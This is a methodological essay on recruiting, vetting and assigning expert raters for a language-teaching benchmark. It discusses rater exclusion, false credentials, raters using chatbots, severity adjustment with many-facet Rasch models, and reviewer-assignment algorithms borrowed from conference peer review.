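The leniency score is the most questionable part of the protocol because it let seniority affect who stayed in the study. If a teacher trainer with 20 years of experience and a teacher with three both spent two minutes on each item and took the same number of screenshots, the protocol could keep the trainer and exclude the teacher.

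It seems better to use experience when deciding whom to admit, and then to judge all raters' work by the same standard. Otherwise, any later comparison of experienced and inexperienced raters is between groups that passed different checks. There is a case for being more lenient about speed with experienced raters, since an experienced test developer may spot a bad mark scheme almost at once, which makes her speed weaker evidence of carelessness. But experienced people are also busy, and some of them click through surveys carelessly.

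In this study, excluding participants must have had little effect on the panel's make-up, because the team removed only 20 of 241. Of those it kept, 85.5% had more than ten years in education. Among all 241, the share must have been between 78% and 87%, regardless of how experienced the 20 were (own calculation). The team could show how much the exclusions changed the ratings by publishing the averages with and without the 20 raters, and with only the hard rule applied.

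Excluding raters because of their ratings can substantially raise measured agreement. Six legal experts labelled documents for *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a benchmark on compliance with the EU's AI Act. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Two of the six had strong biases in opposite directions, and the researchers calculated that removing them would raise alpha to 0.786, even though the other four experts' labels would stay the same. A team that drops unusual raters will therefore report better agreement whether or not those raters were wrong.

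The same problem arises when a team promotes raters for agreeing with others. *RAVEL* (2026) had 36 writing experts score texts, then asked the five who agreed most with their colleagues to recheck all the data for release. This should exclude raters who click at random, but it also leaves the final check to people with conventional taste. The experts received $10 for each set of nine texts. Paying per set rewards speed, so it is more important to check how long raters spend on each one.

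### False credentials

Press reports from 2025 and 2026 describe cases of false credentials but don't show how common they are among raters. Fortune (2025) reported that North Koreans applying for remote IT jobs were using AI to polish their biographies and to coach American stand-ins through interviews. Using a stand-in would also defeat a platform's screening interview unless someone checks that the person interviewed is the one who later does the work.

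The headline of Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) suggests that expert platforms face this threat too, although the article opens with embezzlement by an employee. One anonymous former employee alleged to Gazetteer SF that the accused, who managed a project requiring doctoral-level computer science, had his father do most of the work. If this is true, testing applicants would not have helped, because the manager could bypass the tests.

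A team can look up a lawyer's or doctor's licence in a public register and confirm that the applicant is the person named. For teachers, the best available evidence may be a work email address or a colleague's word, so closed recruitment channels like those of L2-Bench have an advantage.

More intrusive vetting has its own risks. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports at least seven class actions against Mercor after a data breach that allegedly exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Experts with other ways to earn a living are often the people a panel most wants, and they may refuse to be monitored like this.

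### Raters who use language models

A genuine expert may also let a chatbot do the rating. This is especially harmful when the panel is checking an LLM judge, as in Stage C of L2-Bench, because the team would then be comparing one language model with another. Agreement would probably rise, making the judge look better than it is.

The best recent figures on participants' use of language models concern crowd workers who write free text. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected such text. Of those 100, 44 had seen responses they believed came from language models. The true rate is probably higher, since researchers with more than five years' experience reported such responses more often (60%) and many others may not have looked. The paper also cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers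 used language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific admitted using them to answer open-ended questions.

These rates may not apply to experts on a validation panel. Experts need less help and, if they volunteer, have less to gain by cheating. But L2-Bench items are long, and an expert who has to read two lesson plans after a day's work may be tempted to have a chatbot summarise them.

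AI use is also harder to detect on a panel. The most common warning signs in the survey were a style typical of AI and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 64% of the researchers who had seen AI use. Ratings from 1 to 5 have no writing style, so only the second sign applies, and a rater who consults a chatbot may well take longer than one who guesses.

Common precautions against AI use seem to help only somewhat. Of the 44 researchers who saw AI use, 31 had taken precautions (own calculation), mostly warnings and attention checks, and about a third of the 31 had disabled copying and pasting. The precautions may still have worked for researchers who saw no AI use. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude from earlier research that such measures reduce AI use without eliminating it, and note that AI responses can pass standard quality checks. *ProfBench* banned language models at every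 stage of annotation, but a ban depends on honesty unless someone can detect violations.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recruited 165 crowd workers to label political science texts, disabled copying and pasting, and added several checks for bots. The workers agreed with the original human coders less than language models did. If most workers had been submitting a good model's answers, they should have agreed with the coders about as much as the models did. So they were probably doing their own work, though the study can't show whether the safeguards were the reason.

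A team could phone one rater in five and ask why they gave a particular item a low score, which would also expose some false credentials. For a panel of 221, that means 44 ten-minute calls, or a little over seven hours (own calculation). This may be a better use of time than planting an item with a fault that any practitioner would notice, because a strong model might notice it too, and a rater who does only four items would spend a quarter of their time on the test.

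## Why do specialist coverage and cross-validation compete?

Specialist coverage and cross-validation compete because both draw on the panel's fixed number of hours. A test developer who spends 15 minutes on a second opinion about a lesson plan has 15 minutes less for mark schemes, which few other raters can judge. This would hardly matter if the panel had plenty of test developers, but some competencies usually have far fewer specialists than others, and those specialists run out of hours first.

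### What the L2-Bench plan would have cost

Edgell and colleagues wanted five raters per item for Stages A and B, at 15 minutes per rater, and three for Stage C, at 10 minutes per rater. That makes 105 minutes per item, or 2,275 hours for all 1,300 items (own calculation). The methods paper gives about 2,389 hours, or 342 seven-hour days, and does not explain the extra 5%. About 710 people would have shared the work.

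The plan had enough hours in total, but many of them were in the wrong groups. The table compares the hours that the competencies needed with the hours of the groups best able to provide them (own calculations from the plan's hours per group).

| Competencies | Hours needed | Groups | Hours available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning courses, lessons and activities; managing activities; presenting language | 948 | Content | 1,055 |
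| Acting as a conversation partner; giving feedback | 379 | Generalist, learner | 940 |
| Evaluating performance; tracking progress; social and emotional aspects; creating assessments; professional development | 948 | Assessment, teaching, academic | 396 |

The five competencies in the last row had no other primary groups, so backup raters would have had to do at least 552 hours of rating, nearly a quarter of the total. Meanwhile, the generalists and learners had 561 hours more than their two competencies required.

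Rater time was tightest for creating assessments. The benchmark had about 108 items on this competency, which would have taken about 190 hours to rate at 1.75 hours each. The 18 members of the assessment group had 125 hours in total for four competencies. They could have rated 71 of the 108 items if they had worked only on creating assessments, but only 18 if they had divided their time evenly among the four competencies (own calculations). The plan to train textbook writers as backup raters was therefore necessary, since they would have had to rate at least a third of the items on creating assessments.

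There was also less cross-validation than the coverage table suggests. The table lists classroom teachers as primary raters for ten competencies, and they could also rate conversation practice, but the whole teaching group had only 60 hours. At 15 minutes per rating, that allows 240 ratings for nearly 1,200 items, so at least four items in five would have had no rating from the teaching group (own calculation).

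A second opinion, however, takes time only from the group that gives it. The assessment group loses time when one of its test developers reviews a lesson plan, but not when a textbook writer reviews a mark scheme. It therefore makes sense for the large groups to give most of the second opinions, and to give them on the small groups' items.

If too few people signed up, the team planned to cut the number of items, keep the competencies balanced, and prioritize having at least three raters per item, both to rate the item and to check the LLM judge. Each item would then take 75 minutes of rater time, and the assessment group could cover about 100 assessment items if it rated nothing else (own calculation).

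The March 2026 study had a similar result. Edgell and colleagues drew 504 items, 42 for each competency, and aimed for an average of three ratings per item, but only 60% of the items reached three ratings.

The fallback maintains the number of raters on an item but doesn't require them to have different backgrounds, so three textbook writers would satisfy it. If one of the three comes from another group, the item has only two specialists left. Specialist coverage and cross-validation therefore conflict more sharply as the number of raters falls.

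### Three ways to divide the items

Suppose Ana can judge lesson plans and Ben can judge assessments. There are three lesson items (L1 to L3) and three assessment items (A1 to A3).

| Design | Rater | L1 | L2 | L3 | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | Ana | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| | Ben | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Fully crossed | Ana | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| | Ben | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
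| Partly overlapping | Ana | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| | Ben | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

In a nested design, each group rates only its own competency, as in *BizCompass*, where Hao and colleagues kept their two panels apart. In a fully crossed design, everyone rates everything. In the partly overlapping design, both groups rate A1, which makes it an overlap item.

The difference in workload between designs grows quickly with panel size. Take two groups of ten raters and two competencies with 40 items each. A nested design with three ratings per item needs 240 ratings. If three outsiders also rate ten of the assessment items, the total is 270. The fully crossed design, in which every rater rates every item, needs 1,600 ratings, or 400 hours at 15 minutes each (own calculations). In *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a Council of Europe guide for language examiners, Thomas Eckes describes the fully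 crossed design as the best for precision but rarely, if ever, practical.

### Weak items or strict raters?

A group's average rating is roughly the quality of its items minus the group's severity. In a nested design, the gap between two competencies is therefore:

observed gap = difference in item quality − difference in group severity

The team knows the gap but neither of the two differences, and any number of combinations would produce the same gap. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a help page for the rating-analysis program Facets, explains that if two sets of ratings have no connection, all the estimates in one set can move up or down together by any amount without changing how well the model fits the data.

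The ambiguity affects only comparisons between the sets. In a nested design, Ben's group can still pick out the worst mark schemes because the same people are comparing them. A fixed threshold is less safe. The L2-Bench plan was to flag any item whose average rating for authenticity or criteria fell below 2.5, so a severe group would flag more of its items than a lenient one.

Even two groups of raters from the same profession would differ in average severity by chance. In L2-Bench, individual raters' severity had a standard deviation of about 0.40 points on the five-point scale. With ten raters in each group, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of 0.40 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 0.18 points. A gap of up to 0.35 points between two competencies would therefore be unsurprising, even if their items were equally good (own calculations).

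In the L2-Bench pilot, the criteria for presenting language points averaged 3.69, the lowest of any competency, compared with 3.93 overall. Differences in how harshly raters score would alone produce a gap at least that large between two groups of ten raters nearly one time in five (own calculation).

More items would not help, because the same ten people would rate them. More raters would reduce the difference due to chance, to about 0.09 points with 40 in each group (own calculation). But if test developers are generally stricter than teachers, that difference would remain no matter how many of each the team recruited.

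A team can also make an assumption instead of collecting more ratings. Winsteps' *Nested facet designs* describes two options for an exam in which each candidate answers only one question. The analyst can assume that the questions are equally hard, or that the groups of candidates are equally able, which is reasonable if questions were assigned at random. For a benchmark, the equivalent assumptions are that the competencies' items are equally good or that the expert groups are equally severe. The first assumes the result the team is trying to measure. Random assignment would support the second, but some mark schemes would then go to people who have never written one.

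### How overlap items separate the two

Once Ana and Ben have both rated A1, comparing their scores gives a first idea of who is stricter. One shared item is far too little to rely on, but the same comparison works with groups.

Suppose the content group rates its lesson items 4.4 on average, and the assessment group rates its assessment items 3.9. Suppose also that both groups rate some of the assessment items, called overlap items, and that the content group gives these an average of 4.1 and the assessment group 3.8.

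| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the competencies as rated | 4.4 − 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Extra severity of the assessment group, from the overlap items | 4.1 − 3.8 | 0.3 |
| Assessment items on the content group's standard | 3.9 + 0.3 | 4.2 |
| Gap that remains | 4.4 − 4.2 | 0.2 |

More than half of the original gap came from severity. The overlap items here all fall within the assessment group's competency, so its members would have rated them anyway, and only the larger content group did extra work.

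Linacre, who developed the standard model for such data, suggested a minimum overlap of five common raters and five common tasks for linking two tests. Uto (2020) points out in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* that Linacre gave no basis for these numbers.

A rough calculation suggests that a benchmark needs more than five overlap items. The L2-Bench authenticity ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.66 points around each rater's own average, partly because the items themselves differed. Suppose three raters from each group rate every overlap item, and each group splits the work evenly among its ten members. The standard error of the estimated difference in severity between the groups is then at most about 0.17 points with ten overlap items and 0.09 with forty (own calculation).

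So ten overlap items leave about as much uncertainty as using none and assuming that both groups come from the same population. They are still useful because they can reveal a systematic difference between professions, which that assumption rules out. Forty overlap items would require 120 extra ratings, which would take 20 hours if the outsiders do only Stage A.

### Connecting a whole panel

With more than two groups, not every pair of groups needs to share items. Ana's group can share items with Ben's, and Ben's with a third. A design is connected if a chain of shared items and raters links every rater to every other.

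Such chains can depend on very few people. The Council of Europe guide uses ratings from a German writing exam with 18 raters, one of whom read two essays from each of the other 17. Without that rater's 34 extra readings, the other 17 would have split into groups of seven, eight and two, with no way to compare severity between groups.

A team can also lose the connection without noticing. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* analysed 142,030 marks from a British clinical examination for doctors. The full data were connected, as was every group of three exam sittings the researchers tried. But one pair of consecutive sittings, analysed alone, split into 19 separate subsets. Winsteps recommends running the analysis on invented ratings before anyone starts work, which would expose such breaks while the team can still change the plan.

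A ring is probably the connected design that needs the fewest ratings. In *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, 99 raters each judged four pieces of music, sharing two with the previous rater and two with the next, and the last rater shared two with the first. Each piece got only two ratings. But comparing two raters on opposite sides of the ring means going through dozens of others, and the error grows with every step.

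Giving all raters the same few items avoids this. *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) found that when most examinees get only one rating, standard errors are smallest if all raters score a common set. Giving every examinee two ratings was even more precise.

In *Strengthening the Ties That Bind* (Myford, 2000), all raters in a scoring session for the Test of Spoken English rated six benchmark tapes in addition to their normal work. Even smaller sets of these tapes were enough to place all the raters on one scale, though high-scoring tapes gave the most stable links and low-scoring tapes the least stable.

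That preference may not carry over to benchmarks. L2-Bench items averaged 4.42 for authenticity, and if everyone gives an item a 5, its scores can't show who is stricter. A team would do better to choose overlap items that got mixed scores in a pilot.

A common set also uses up much of the raters' time when they have little to give. L2-Bench's volunteers rated about four items in their hour, so two common items would take half of it. It may be better for a few people with more time to link the groups, like the rater in the German exam, but any peculiarity in their standards would then affect every comparison between groups.

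### The many-facet Rasch model

Subtracting averages works when groups overlap evenly, but real panels have raters who rated three items, items with two ratings, and groups that overlap by different amounts. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989, estimates item quality and rater severity together from the available ratings, without filling in missing ones.

The model is mostly used for exams, where it measures the ability of the people who took them, but it also works for texts. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to ratings of summaries by people and by language models. In the same form, for a benchmark item, it is:

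ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − α − δ − τ(k)

P(k) is the probability that a rater gives the item a score of k, and P(k − 1) is the probability of the score just below. The item's quality is θ and the rater's severity is α. The question has a difficulty δ, since a high score may be harder to get for criteria than for authenticity. τ(k) measures how hard it is to move up from k − 1 to k. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, measured in logits.

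Suppose an item has a quality of 2, the question has a difficulty of 0, and the step from 4 to 5 has a threshold of 1. If Ana's severity is 0, the right-hand side is 1, so the odds that she gives a 5 rather than a 4 are about 2.7 to 1, or a probability of about 73%. If Ben's severity is 1, the right-hand side is 0, so he gives a 4 and a 5 equally often (own calculation).

Measuring rater severity in logits corrects for the upper limit of the rating scale. A lenient rater can't give more than 5, so strict and lenient raters look more alike on excellent items than they are. The same difference in logits may change the rating by half a point on a middling item but by only a tenth of a point on a very good one.

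The German exam shows how far raw averages can mislead. Two raters gave almost the same average score, 3.48 and 3.45 out of 5. After adjustment for the essays each had read, their averages were 3.94 and 3.15, because the first was a lenient rater with weak essays and the second a severe rater with strong ones. All the raters had extensive training, so training alone evidently does not make severity uniform.

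The standard model gives each rater one severity for everything. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises this assumption, since a rater may be harsher on some subjects than others, or change during the work. A panel grouped by competency depends on this assumption. In the worked example, the content group's ratings of assessment items represent its general standard. But textbook writers may miss faults in mark schemes and so rate them more generously than lesson plans. The calculation would then exaggerate the assessment group's severity and make the assessment items look better than they are.

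A language model might connect the groups, since it can rate every item inexpensively. *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* takes up a similar idea for essay exams marked by different sets of raters. But an automated rater's severity needs checking just as a human rater's does, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes. A benchmark team would have to know that the model is equally strict on lesson plans and mark schemes, and to check this it would need people who can judge both.

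### Severity and real disagreement

When Ana and Ben disagree about an item, one of them may be stricter, or they may have noticed different things. Generalizability theory, which *A taxonomy of reliability indices for cluster‐level constructs* traces to Cronbach and Brennan, divides the variation in ratings among its sources. A crossed design makes it possible to distinguish these two explanations, because severity affects all of a rater's scores, whereas a real disagreement affects particular items. Separating real disagreement from random error requires repeated ratings.

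*Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments* (Kreiter, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) shows why ratings are hard to interpret without crossing. The researchers analysed ratings of 299 medical students, each rated twice by each of three raters. Differences between students accounted for 23% of the variance, differences between raters for 59%, and occasions and other error for 18%. Because the analysis treated each student as having a separate set of raters, the researchers could not tell how much of the 59% came from raters' severity and how much from their reactions to particular students. They consider the second more worrying because it may mean that the raters were not judging the same thing.

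The study also gives an idea of what each additional rater is worth. For n raters who each give one rating, reliability is:

reliability = V(student) / (V(student) + (V(rater) + V(occasion)) / n)

Here V is the variance from each source, and 1 is perfect reliability. Reliability is 0.24 with one rater, 0.49 with three and 0.61 with five. Ten ratings from a single rater reach only 0.29. Judging by these figures, dropping from five raters to three, as in the L2-Bench fallback, probably reduces reliability meaningfully, though ratings of students on hospital wards may behave differently from ratings of benchmark items.

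Cross-validation in a benchmark is meant to find particular items that groups of experts disagree about. Differences in severity, or how strictly each group rates overall, can be subtracted. Suppose teachers rate most mark schemes 0.3 points higher than test developers do, but rate one scheme two points lower because marking a single script with it takes 20 minutes. The 0.3 points are a difference in standards, but the low rating reflects a fault in the item that the test developers, the specialists here, missed. A team that asks experts from outside the specialty to rate only a handful of the specialists' items can estimate the difference in standards but will miss most faults like this one.

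### When an outsider's rating does harm

An administrator who has never written a test may rate a mark scheme almost at random. Averaging that rating with those of three test developers could make the result less accurate, and collecting it would take up the administrator's time.

Adding an outsider to a panel of specialists makes the average rating more accurate only if her errors are small enough. Suppose n specialists each have an error variance of s², the outsider has an error variance of v, and all the errors are independent. The specialists' average has an error variance of s²/n. With the outsider, it becomes (ns² + v) / (n + 1)², which is smaller only if v is less than (2 + 1/n)s². With three specialists, the outsider improves the average as long as the standard deviation of her errors is less than about 1.5 times theirs (own calculation).

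The calculation fails if outsiders make the same mistake. If most of them assume a neatly formatted mark scheme is a good one, their errors will not cancel out, and recruiting more of them will move the average further from the truth.

The best reply to the objection is to ask the groups different questions. Everyone on the panel can judge whether a request is realistic from their own side of the profession, while only specialists judge whether the criteria are technically correct. L2-Bench asked all its raters the same questions about authenticity and criteria, even though it planned to recruit advanced learners for their views on fluency and ethics. A learner may be able to tell whether an explanation sounds natural but not whether a rubric separates good answers from poor ones.

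This division also takes little time. If rating authenticity alone takes five minutes per item, three outsiders could each rate all 108 assessment items in the original plan in a combined 27 hours (own calculation), without taking any of the test developers' time.

The overlap then covers only authenticity, which leaves one gap. A group that is strict about realism may be lenient about criteria, so the ratings of technical correctness remain nested, and nobody can safely compare them across competencies. Closing the gap requires people with both kinds of expertise, such as test developers who used to teach. L2-Bench could have found them through its intake survey. If four of them each rated ten lesson plans, that would take ten hours, or 8% of the assessment group's 125 (own calculation), and those hours would come from the competency that already had too few.

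## How should items be assigned to raters?

Conference organisers match thousands of papers with reviewers who each know only part of a field, and much of what they have learned about assignment also applies to benchmarks.

### Assignment as a problem with constraints

Let x(i, j) be 1 if rater i rates item j and 0 otherwise, and let s(i, j) be a score for how well the rater's expertise fits the item. The team chooses the values of x that make the total fit as large as possible:

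maximise the sum of s(i, j) × x(i, j) over all raters and items

The choice has to meet four constraints:

- x(i, j) is 0 if rater i is not eligible for the competency of item j.
- Each item gets n ratings.
- Rater i gives at most h(i) ratings, which is the number that fits into the hours offered.
- At least m of each item's ratings come from outside the specialist group.

This is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Integer programs can take very long to solve, but this one is easy because it is equivalent to a flow through a network. At most h(i) ratings flow from a source to each rater i, and from there at most one flows to each item the rater may judge. Each item has n − m places for specialists and m for outsiders, and a rater connects only to the places that match their expertise.

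Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2018), in *PeerReview4All*, build a similar network to assign conference papers to reviewers. They note that when all the capacities are whole numbers, an algorithm can quickly find a largest flow that is also in whole numbers, so no rater is assigned half an item. Assignment is also feasible at the size of an expert panel. L2-Bench had 367 practitioners and 504 items, or about 185,000 possible pairs (own calculation). Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, matched 20,000 papers with 22,000 reviewers in under 20 minutes, with several extra constraints.

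### An example with six raters

Suppose a benchmark has two items on lesson planning (L1 and L2), two on feedback (F1 and F2) and two on creating assessments (A1 and A2). Each item needs ratings from two specialists and one outsider, which makes 18 ratings. The six raters have time for 20 in total.

| Rater | Ratings available | Lesson planning | Feedback | Assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, teacher | 4 | Specialist | Specialist | Outsider |
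| Ben, test developer | 3 | Outsider | Not eligible | Specialist |
| Carol, test developer and former teacher | 3 | Specialist | Specialist | Specialist |
| Dan, textbook writer | 4 | Specialist | Specialist | Outsider |
| Eva, researcher on feedback | 4 | Outsider | Specialist | Not eligible |
| Finn, advanced learner | 2 | Not eligible | Outsider | Not eligible |

To keep things simple, let every permitted pair have the same fit, so that the aim is just to fill as many places as possible. It helps to start with the places that have the fewest candidates. Only Ben and Carol are assessment specialists, so both must rate A1 and A2. Only Finn can be the outsider for feedback, so he takes F1 and F2. The remaining places leave some choice, and this is one complete solution:

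| Item | Specialists | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Ana, Dan | Ben |
| L2 | Ana, Carol | Eva |
| F1 | Ana, Eva | Finn |
| F2 | Dan, Eva | Finn |
| A1 | Ben, Carol | Dan |
| A2 | Ben, Carol | Ana |

A careless assignment would probably waste Carol's time, because she can rate every kind of item. If she rated L1, L2 and F1 first, she would have no time for assessments, and A1 and A2 would each lack a specialist. The other raters would have time for four more ratings but could not usefully give any of them.

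The team can also use the calculation to decide whom to recruit. If Ben dropped out, the best possible assignment would fill 16 places and leave two empty, both for assessment specialists, so recruiting another teacher would not help. *Scholarly Data Taxonomy Management* (2026) treats choosing new reviewers and assigning papers as intractable to optimise together, so it chooses the reviewers first and then assigns the papers. With only twelve competencies, a benchmark team could count the empty places in each and recruit people to fill them.

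### The L2-Bench procedure

With 504 randomly sampled items, 42 for each competency, Edgell and colleagues needed 1,512 ratings in March 2026 to reach their target average of three per item. They matched raters to competencies from the intake survey and allocated the items by these rules:

1. The 56 assessment specialists got at most three competencies each, to concentrate their time on assessment.
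2. Everyone else got at most eight competencies, and the algorithm filled the remaining places with the rarest competencies first.
3. Everyone got at least two competencies, to keep the work interesting.
4. Within these limits, the team allocated items at random.
5. The number of items depended on the time offered. An hour meant four items, and three and a half hours about eight, at 25 minutes each. Raters could then ask for more in blocks of six, up to a total of 30, or about 12.5 hours of work (own calculations).

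The limit of three was sensible but perhaps not strict enough. About 42 of the 221 raters in the final panel had assessment expertise, and raters gave 6.5 ratings each on average. (The results paper lists 3.1 ratings per practitioner, but this appears to be the average per item.) The table shows how many ratings these 42 raters would have given to items on creating assessments if each had divided their ratings evenly among their competencies (own calculations).

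| Competencies per specialist | Ratings for creating assessments | Needed for three per item |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 34 | 126 |
| 3 | 92 | 126 |
| 2 | 138 | 126 |

With a limit of two, the specialists might have covered the whole competency without help.

The rule that each rater be assigned at least two competencies is harder to judge, because the results paper does not explain how the algorithm chose a second one for someone whose answers pointed to only one. If it picked a rare competency, that person may have rated items they had no particular qualification to assess.

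All five rules concern people, and none guarantees that an item gets three ratings or ratings from more than one background. The procedure therefore lacked two of the four constraints in the integer program. The team collected 1,447 ratings, 96% of the target, yet 30 of the 504 items got no rating and only 60% got at least three.

### Why so many items fell short

Chance explains nearly all of the shortfall. If 1,447 ratings land on 504 items at random, each item gets 2.87 on average, and the number on any one item follows a Poisson distribution:

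P(k ratings) = e^(−2.87) × 2.87^k / k!

This would leave 5.7% of items (about 29) with no rating, 16.3% with one, 23.3% with two and about 55% with three or more. About 300 ratings would go to items that already had three, which would take 75 hours at 15 minutes per rating (own calculations).

Assigning every item the same number of raters in advance would still have left some items with fewer ratings than others, because dropout would have affected some items more than others. If the team had assigned each item to exactly five people, 1,447 of the 2,520 planned ratings (57%) would have arrived. The table compares this approach with directing each rating to an item that still needs one (own calculations, except for the L2-Bench row).

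| Method | Items without a rating | Items with at least three |
|---|---|---|
| Random scatter | 29 | 276 (55%) |
| Five raters per item in advance, 57% of ratings completed | 7 | 321 (64%) |
| Each rating directed to an item that needs it | 21 | 482 (96%) |
| L2-Bench | 30 | 60% |

It is unclear whether the 60% refers to all 504 items or only to the 474 that received a rating, so the count is either about 302 or about 284, both close to the random result.

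The figure of 482 is too high because it is based on the assumption that any rater can rate any item, but limiting raters to their competencies would have lowered it only slightly. Edgell and colleagues report the number of Stage B comparisons for each competency, from 100 for social and emotional aspects to 142 for professional development. Creating assessments, where the team had expected the worst coverage, had 106. If raters had made the same number of comparisons in each competency but directed them to the items that needed them, 458 items would have had three (own calculation). Comparisons were reasonably well balanced across competencies. The main problem was that some items within each competency got five or six ratings while others got one.

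### Releasing items in batches

Edgell and colleagues recommend that future studies release items in batches, each only after every item in the previous batch has reached its target number of ratings. If fewer raters take part than expected, the study ends with fewer items, but nearly all of them have enough ratings.

An alternative is to always offer the items with the fewest ratings. *Accurator* (2017) describes a tool for annotating cultural heritage objects that does this by default. It skips objects the person has already annotated and picks at random from those that the fewest people have annotated. With 1,447 ratings, this method would have given 439 of the L2-Bench items three ratings and the other 65 two. If the study had stopped after 1,000 ratings, almost every item would have had two and none would have had three, whereas batches would have given 333 items three ratings (own calculations).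 Offering the least-rated items first therefore seems better for a quick search for bad items, and batches seem better if the team needs a fixed number of ratings per item.

In a batch, the people who log in first could do most of the rating. If a batch had 60 items, five per competency, a rater who did the L2-Bench maximum of 30 would rate half of it. If that rater were severe, the whole batch would look worse than the next one. Limiting how many items each person can rate per batch would prevent this. The team should also choose the items in each batch at random within each competency, so that a difference between batches is more likely to come from the raters than from the items.

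A second risk is that specialists who arrive late find nothing left to rate. The five assessment items in such a batch have 15 places for raters, which four volunteers with an hour each could fill on the first evening. If these volunteers were textbook writers trained as backup raters, a test developer who logged in a week later would find that non-specialists had already rated the items she was recruited for. But if the platform keeps those places for test developers, one unfinished mark scheme can delay the next batch for everyone.

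Both problems are easier to manage if each competency has its own queue, so that a delay in assessment does not stop work on lesson plans. Within a queue, the platform can reserve some places for specialists and some for outsiders. The L2-Bench study ran for eleven days, so the team could have reserved the specialist places for the first eight days and then opened them to trained backups. The platform also has to hold a place while someone works on an item, and free it if they don't finish within, say, a day.

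*Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (Leyton-Brown, Mausam and colleagues, 2022) describes a related method that the AI conference AAAI used in 2021, when it split reviewing into two phases. Each paper first got two reviewers. If both confidently recommended rejection, the organisers rejected the paper, which happened to 2,615 papers. In the second phase, the organisers assigned more reviewers to the remaining papers, for a total of at least four each, and replaced missing reviews.

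A benchmark team could likewise start with two raters per item. For the L2-Bench sample, that would take 1,008 ratings, leaving 439 for items where a rating was missing or the first two raters disagreed (own calculation). Sound items would get fewer ratings than doubtful ones, which is efficient for finding faults. But the team would have to allow for this when calculating averages or agreement, since the number of ratings would depend on the first raters' judgments.

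### Scoring the fit between raters and items

The six-rater example treated all permitted pairs as equally good. Conferences usually score each pair, most famously with the Toronto Paper Matching System, which compares the text of a submission with a reviewer's academic profile. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) gives the formula that one large machine learning conference used:

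score = b × (text similarity + subject similarity)

Both similarities range from 0 to 1, and b ranges from 0.25 to 1 depending on how willing the reviewer is to take the paper.

Classroom teachers seldom have publications to compare. Xi, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *Who is a Better Matchmaker?*, had the same problem when matching 231 judges with 101 ventures at a Harvard startup competition. Their algorithm computed fit from short biographies, declared expertise and the ventures' applications. Each venture needed 12 judges, no judge could take more than seven ventures, and judges could rate only ventures in their own track, such as healthcare. Judges rated the matches without knowing how each was made, giving the algorithm's an average of 3.90 out of 5 and the manual ones 3.94. The difference was not statistically significant, and the algorithm took hours instead of a week.

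The judges rated their own suitability, so the study can't show that they made equally good decisions. Still, it suggests that a few sentences about a person's work are enough for a reasonable match. L2-Bench could have used its survey flags similarly, scoring current test writers higher than former ones.

### Total fit and the worst-served item

Assigning items to maximize the total fit score, as the Toronto system aims to do, can be unfair. Stelmakh and colleagues show why with a small example in which three reviewers (here, raters) each take one of three papers (here, items).

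| | Item a | Item b | Item c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rater 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Rater 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Giving item a to rater 1, b to rater 2 and c to rater 3 produces the highest total fit, 1.5, but rater 2 knows nothing about item b. If raters 2 and 3 swap items, the total falls only to 1.45, and the worst fit rises from 0 to 0.2.

*PeerReview4All* presents an algorithm for finding assignments like the second one. It starts with no permitted pairs and adds them in order of fit, best first, until a complete assignment is possible. In the example, it must permit pairs with a fit as low as 0.2, because rater 2 has no better match. When papers need several reviewers, the algorithm builds several candidate assignments and keeps the one whose worst-matched paper has the best fit. It then fixes that paper's reviewers and repeats the process for the rest, so that one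 paper with no good match does not lead to worse assignments for the others. The result is approximate because finding the fairest assignment exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case.

*Paper Matching with Local Fairness Constraints* (2019) presents a faster method, FairFlow, which first assigns reviewers to maximize total fit and then moves reviewers from the best-served papers to the worst-served ones. FairFlow does not guarantee a particular level of fairness, but in experiments on conference data it often came close to a slower method that does.

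A benchmark team has good reason to care about the item whose raters fit it worst. If only weak raters see a faulty mark scheme, it may stay in the benchmark and distort every model's score, whereas adding a fourth specialist to a sound lesson plan changes very little. Adding up fit scores can hide a poor match, because three administrators with a fit of 0.3 each would count the same as one test developer with 0.9, even if none of the three could spot a faulty mark scheme. Stelmakh and colleagues address this by letting organisers transform the scores, for example to count only reviewers above a threshold. For assessment items, the threshold could be experience of writing tests.

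### What outside ratings cost in fit

Ratings from a second background lower the total fit, since outsiders are by definition less expert. Leyton-Brown and colleagues handle such conflicts with penalties for broken rules. If fit runs from 0 to 1 and the penalty for breaking a rule is 0.1, the program will keep the rule only if doing so worsens the match by at most 0.1. The program can then always find an assignment, even when the rules can't all be satisfied at once.

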